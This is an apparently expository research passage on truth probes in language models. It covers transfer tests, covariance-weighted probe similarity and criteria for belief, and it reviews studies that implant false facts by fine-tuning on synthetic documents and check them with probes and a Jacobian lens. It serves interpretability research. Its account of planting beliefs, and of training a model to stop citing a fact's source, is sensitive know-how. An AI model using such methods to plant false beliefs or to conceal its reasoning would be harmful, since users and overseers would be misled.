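Ying and colleagues argue that training on one domain may fail to find a general truth direction even if one exists. A small example shows that their reasoning is sound. Suppose the first coordinate differs by 2 between true and false statements in both domains A and B, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The second coordinate differs by 6 in domain A, but in domain B it encodes only the topic, with a standard deviation of 5.

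A mass-mean probe trained on domain A points along (2, 6). In domain B, the average scores of true and false statements differ by 4, but the noise in those scores has a standard deviation of √(2² × 1² + 6² × 5²) ≈ 30. The AUROC is therefore only about 0.54, so the transfer test does not detect the general direction that exists. That direction is the first coordinate, which alone would give an AUROC of 0.92 in domain B.

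Training on both domains would reveal the problem with the second coordinate. This fits Ying and colleagues' main positive result, that a probe trained on all their domains does about as well on each domain as the best single-domain probe.

However, joint training can also succeed when the domains share no truth feature. Suppose each of eight domains has its own coordinate in which the means for true and false statements differ by 6, and every coordinate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A probe that sums all eight coordinates has a gap of 6 between its mean outputs for true and false statements in every domain, with a standard deviation of √8 ≈ 2.8. Its AUROC is about 0.93 in every domain, even though no single feature represents truth in more than one. Ying and colleagues consider a similar explanation for why their general direction detects truth but does not steer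 the model towards it.

They also extracted five general directions at right angles to one another. They trained a probe on all the domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until they had five. The first direction was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the domain, and the others also worked across domains.

In the eight-coordinate example, this procedure would find only one general direction. Once that direction is removed, the weights of any remaining direction add up to zero, so they can't be positive for every domain. Finding five general directions therefore requires each domain to have several cues, but the domains don't have to share them. The domains do seem to have many cues of their own. After removing the general directions and nine others shared by some domains, Ying and colleagues still found directions that worked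 almost only in one domain.

A better test leaves one domain out of the joint training. A probe that has found a shared feature should still work on the missing domain, while one that combines unrelated cues should fail. The experiment with 41 datasets comes close to this design. Logistic regression reached 69.2% on new kinds of task, compared with 79.1% when the training data included the test datasets. This suggests that the tasks share a signal, although it is weaker than joint training makes it appear and may include writing style.

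### Why angles between probes mislead

Researchers have also treated large angles between probes from different domains as evidence against a general direction. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine similarity explains only 56% of the variation in transfer between their datasets. A version that takes the spread of the data into account explains 98%:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

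Here a and b are the probe directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. Suppose a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3), and the data's two coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 100 and 1. The ordinary cosine similarity is (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8, so the probes seem nearly opposite. The new measure gives (100 − 9) / (100 + 9) ≈ 0.83, because the scores of both probes depend mostly on the first coordinate.

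This measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It predicts transfer so well partly because the test domain's own probe nearly reproduces the labels, so another probe whose scores agree with it will also agree with the labels. The measure is a good reason to distrust angles, but it largely repeats the transfer result, so it is not independent evidence of a general direction.

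### Readable, computed and believed

Transfer tests show whether a probe can decode truth at a site. They don't establish the stronger claim that the model computes truth there, or the separate claim that the model believes what the probe decodes.

To support the first claim, a researcher needs held-out data and controls for other features. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* also tested whether the probe itself could create the signal. When Llama-3.1-8B had randomly initialised weights, the AUROC on statements about animals was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. The signal therefore comes from training the language model, but the test doesn't show which layer produced it.

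To show that the model computes truth at a site, a researcher has to check that the signal is absent from earlier layers and tokens, and that removing the suspected component's output weakens the signal later in the network. Where the signal first appears also depends on the probe. A nonlinear probe can work out truth by combining whether the city and country match with whether the statement is negated, but a linear probe works only after the model has combined them. The layer where a linear probe starts to work may therefore be where the model rearranges information it already had.

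For belief, philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*:

| Condition | What it requires | Can a probe at one site test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right about things the model should know | Yes, with labelled statements |
| Coherence | Its values for related statements fit together logically | Yes, with negations and combinations of statements |
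| Uniformity | It works in the same way across subjects | Partly, with data from many subjects |
| Use | The model relies on it when producing output | No, this requires an intervention |

High accuracy can be evidence that a probe doesn't measure the model's beliefs, if the probe is also right about facts that the model sincerely gets wrong. Such a probe follows the researcher's labels instead of the model's beliefs. Researchers should therefore test accuracy on facts that the model knows.

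AUROC is a poor test of coherence because it only measures ranking. Suppose a probe gives true affirmative statements a probability of 0.9 and false ones 0.3, while true negations get 0.8 and false ones 0.6. The AUROC is 1 for each group. But the probe gives "Paris is in France" 0.9 and "Paris is not in France" 0.6, which add up to 1.5 instead of 1. To test coherence, a researcher has to compare the probabilities within each pair, as the method of Burns and colleagues does during training. A conjunction should also never be more probable than either of its parts.

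The dispute about general directions matters for belief because it bears on uniformity, which is whether the model represents truth in the same way across subjects. A probe trained on eight subjects could be accurate on all of them by combining eight unrelated cues, even though the model has no shared representation of truth. Testing the probe on a subject left out of training is therefore a better test of uniformity than measuring its accuracy after training on all the subjects together. Testing whether the model uses the representation requires steering or patching. Measuring the effect on a single output such as "TRUE" or "FALSE" is a narrow test, since a belief should also affect what the model does on related tasks.

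### Judging whether a model believes an implanted fact

Researchers sometimes train false facts into a model, for example to study how it behaves in a situation they can't stage directly. They then want to know whether the model believes the fact or only repeats it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents that treat a claim as true, such as the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For comparison, the researchers also tried to convince the unmodified model with a system prompt.

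Their standard probe test has three steps:

1. Train a logistic regression probe on true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, using the final token at layer 35 of 80.
2. Take a question about the implanted fact and append either the implanted answer or the original one.
3. Count the implant as successful only if the probe labels the implanted answer true and the original answer false.

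A probe that labelled each answer at random would pass this rule only 25% of the time. Fine-tuning and prompting both passed for most facts, but did worse on facts that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

The probe gave the same result for the prompted and fine-tuned models, but the models behaved differently in two other tests. Slocum and colleagues told the models to answer from first principles in one test, and had a second model argue against the implanted fact in the other. The prompted model often gave the fact up, while the fine-tuned models mostly defended it unless it was very implausible.

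One possible reason is that the probe detects what is true given the prompt, much as premises shifted the probes of Schouten and colleagues. The behavioural tests are also an unequal comparison, because a prompted model can disregard the system prompt, where the claim is a separate piece of text, whereas a fine-tuned model has no such text to disregard. A model may therefore have accepted a claim even if it gives it up under pressure.

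A stricter test gave different results for many of the fine-tuned facts. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and included 20 others that they had not implanted. They trained each probe at layer 15 on all but one of the facts, then tested it on the one left out. The probes identified most of the implanted false facts as false, but missed all the invented events dated after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five dated before it.

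The two tests read similar relative depths (0.44 and 0.47), so depth probably doesn't explain the change. The models differ in size, but the probes' training data differ more. The first probe learned from ordinary facts, while the second learned from examples of implanted falsehoods and could use any feature that distinguishes them. Slocum and colleagues found that one of the stricter probes responded partly to hypothetical scenarios and to how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents also contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text. The model may therefore represent an implanted fact differently without disbelieving it.

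### Whether another site would change the verdict

The choice of token is limited here, because no token before the answer can distinguish the implanted answer from the original one. Choosing the layer leaves more room for error. An early-layer probe might detect only that "cake" and "450°F" go together, an association the model learned from tens of thousands of documents. The probe would then classify the implanted fact as true even if nothing resembling a belief had changed. Testing it on "Cakes do not bake at 450°F" would expose this problem. A late-layer probe might instead detect the answer the model is about to give.

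Researchers could use prompted facts to search for a better probing site. They could sweep layers and answer tokens for places where prompted and fine-tuned facts look different, then confirm the result on new facts. If they found no such site, a truth probe would be a poor way to distinguish a model's acceptance of a prompt from a lasting change in the model.

In another model, Qwen3-8B, a readout that doesn't use a truth probe does separate false facts given in the prompt from those learned through fine-tuning. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) decoded the model's middle-layer activations into words with a Jacobian lens, a linear map that estimates how an activation affects the final layer. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared much more often when the original model had a false fact in its prompt than when it had none. They were rare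 in a model fine-tuned on that fact.

This seems to contradict the finding that the standard probe classified most prompted facts as true, but the studies used different prompts and models as well as different readouts. Slocum and colleagues used the most effective of 20 persuasive system prompts, while Sutradhar and Roger placed the fact in a tag without arguing for it. The models also differ in size and family. Applying both readouts to the same model and prompts would show whether the lens detects doubt that the probe misses.

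The choice of token made little difference to the lens results. Sutradhar and Roger averaged over the response tokens and got similar results when they used only the prompt. They also applied the lens to a model they had trained to treat any fact in the tag as its own knowledge, and the words for falsity were also rare in that model.

They then trained this model further, rewarding it for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. They warn that this makes their behavioural measure of belief harder to trust, because the model may have learned only to stop mentioning the prompt. The lens was not part of the reward, so it is a more independent check. But it counts only words on a fixed list, so it could miss doubt that the model represents in other terms, such as "fictional" or "supposedly".
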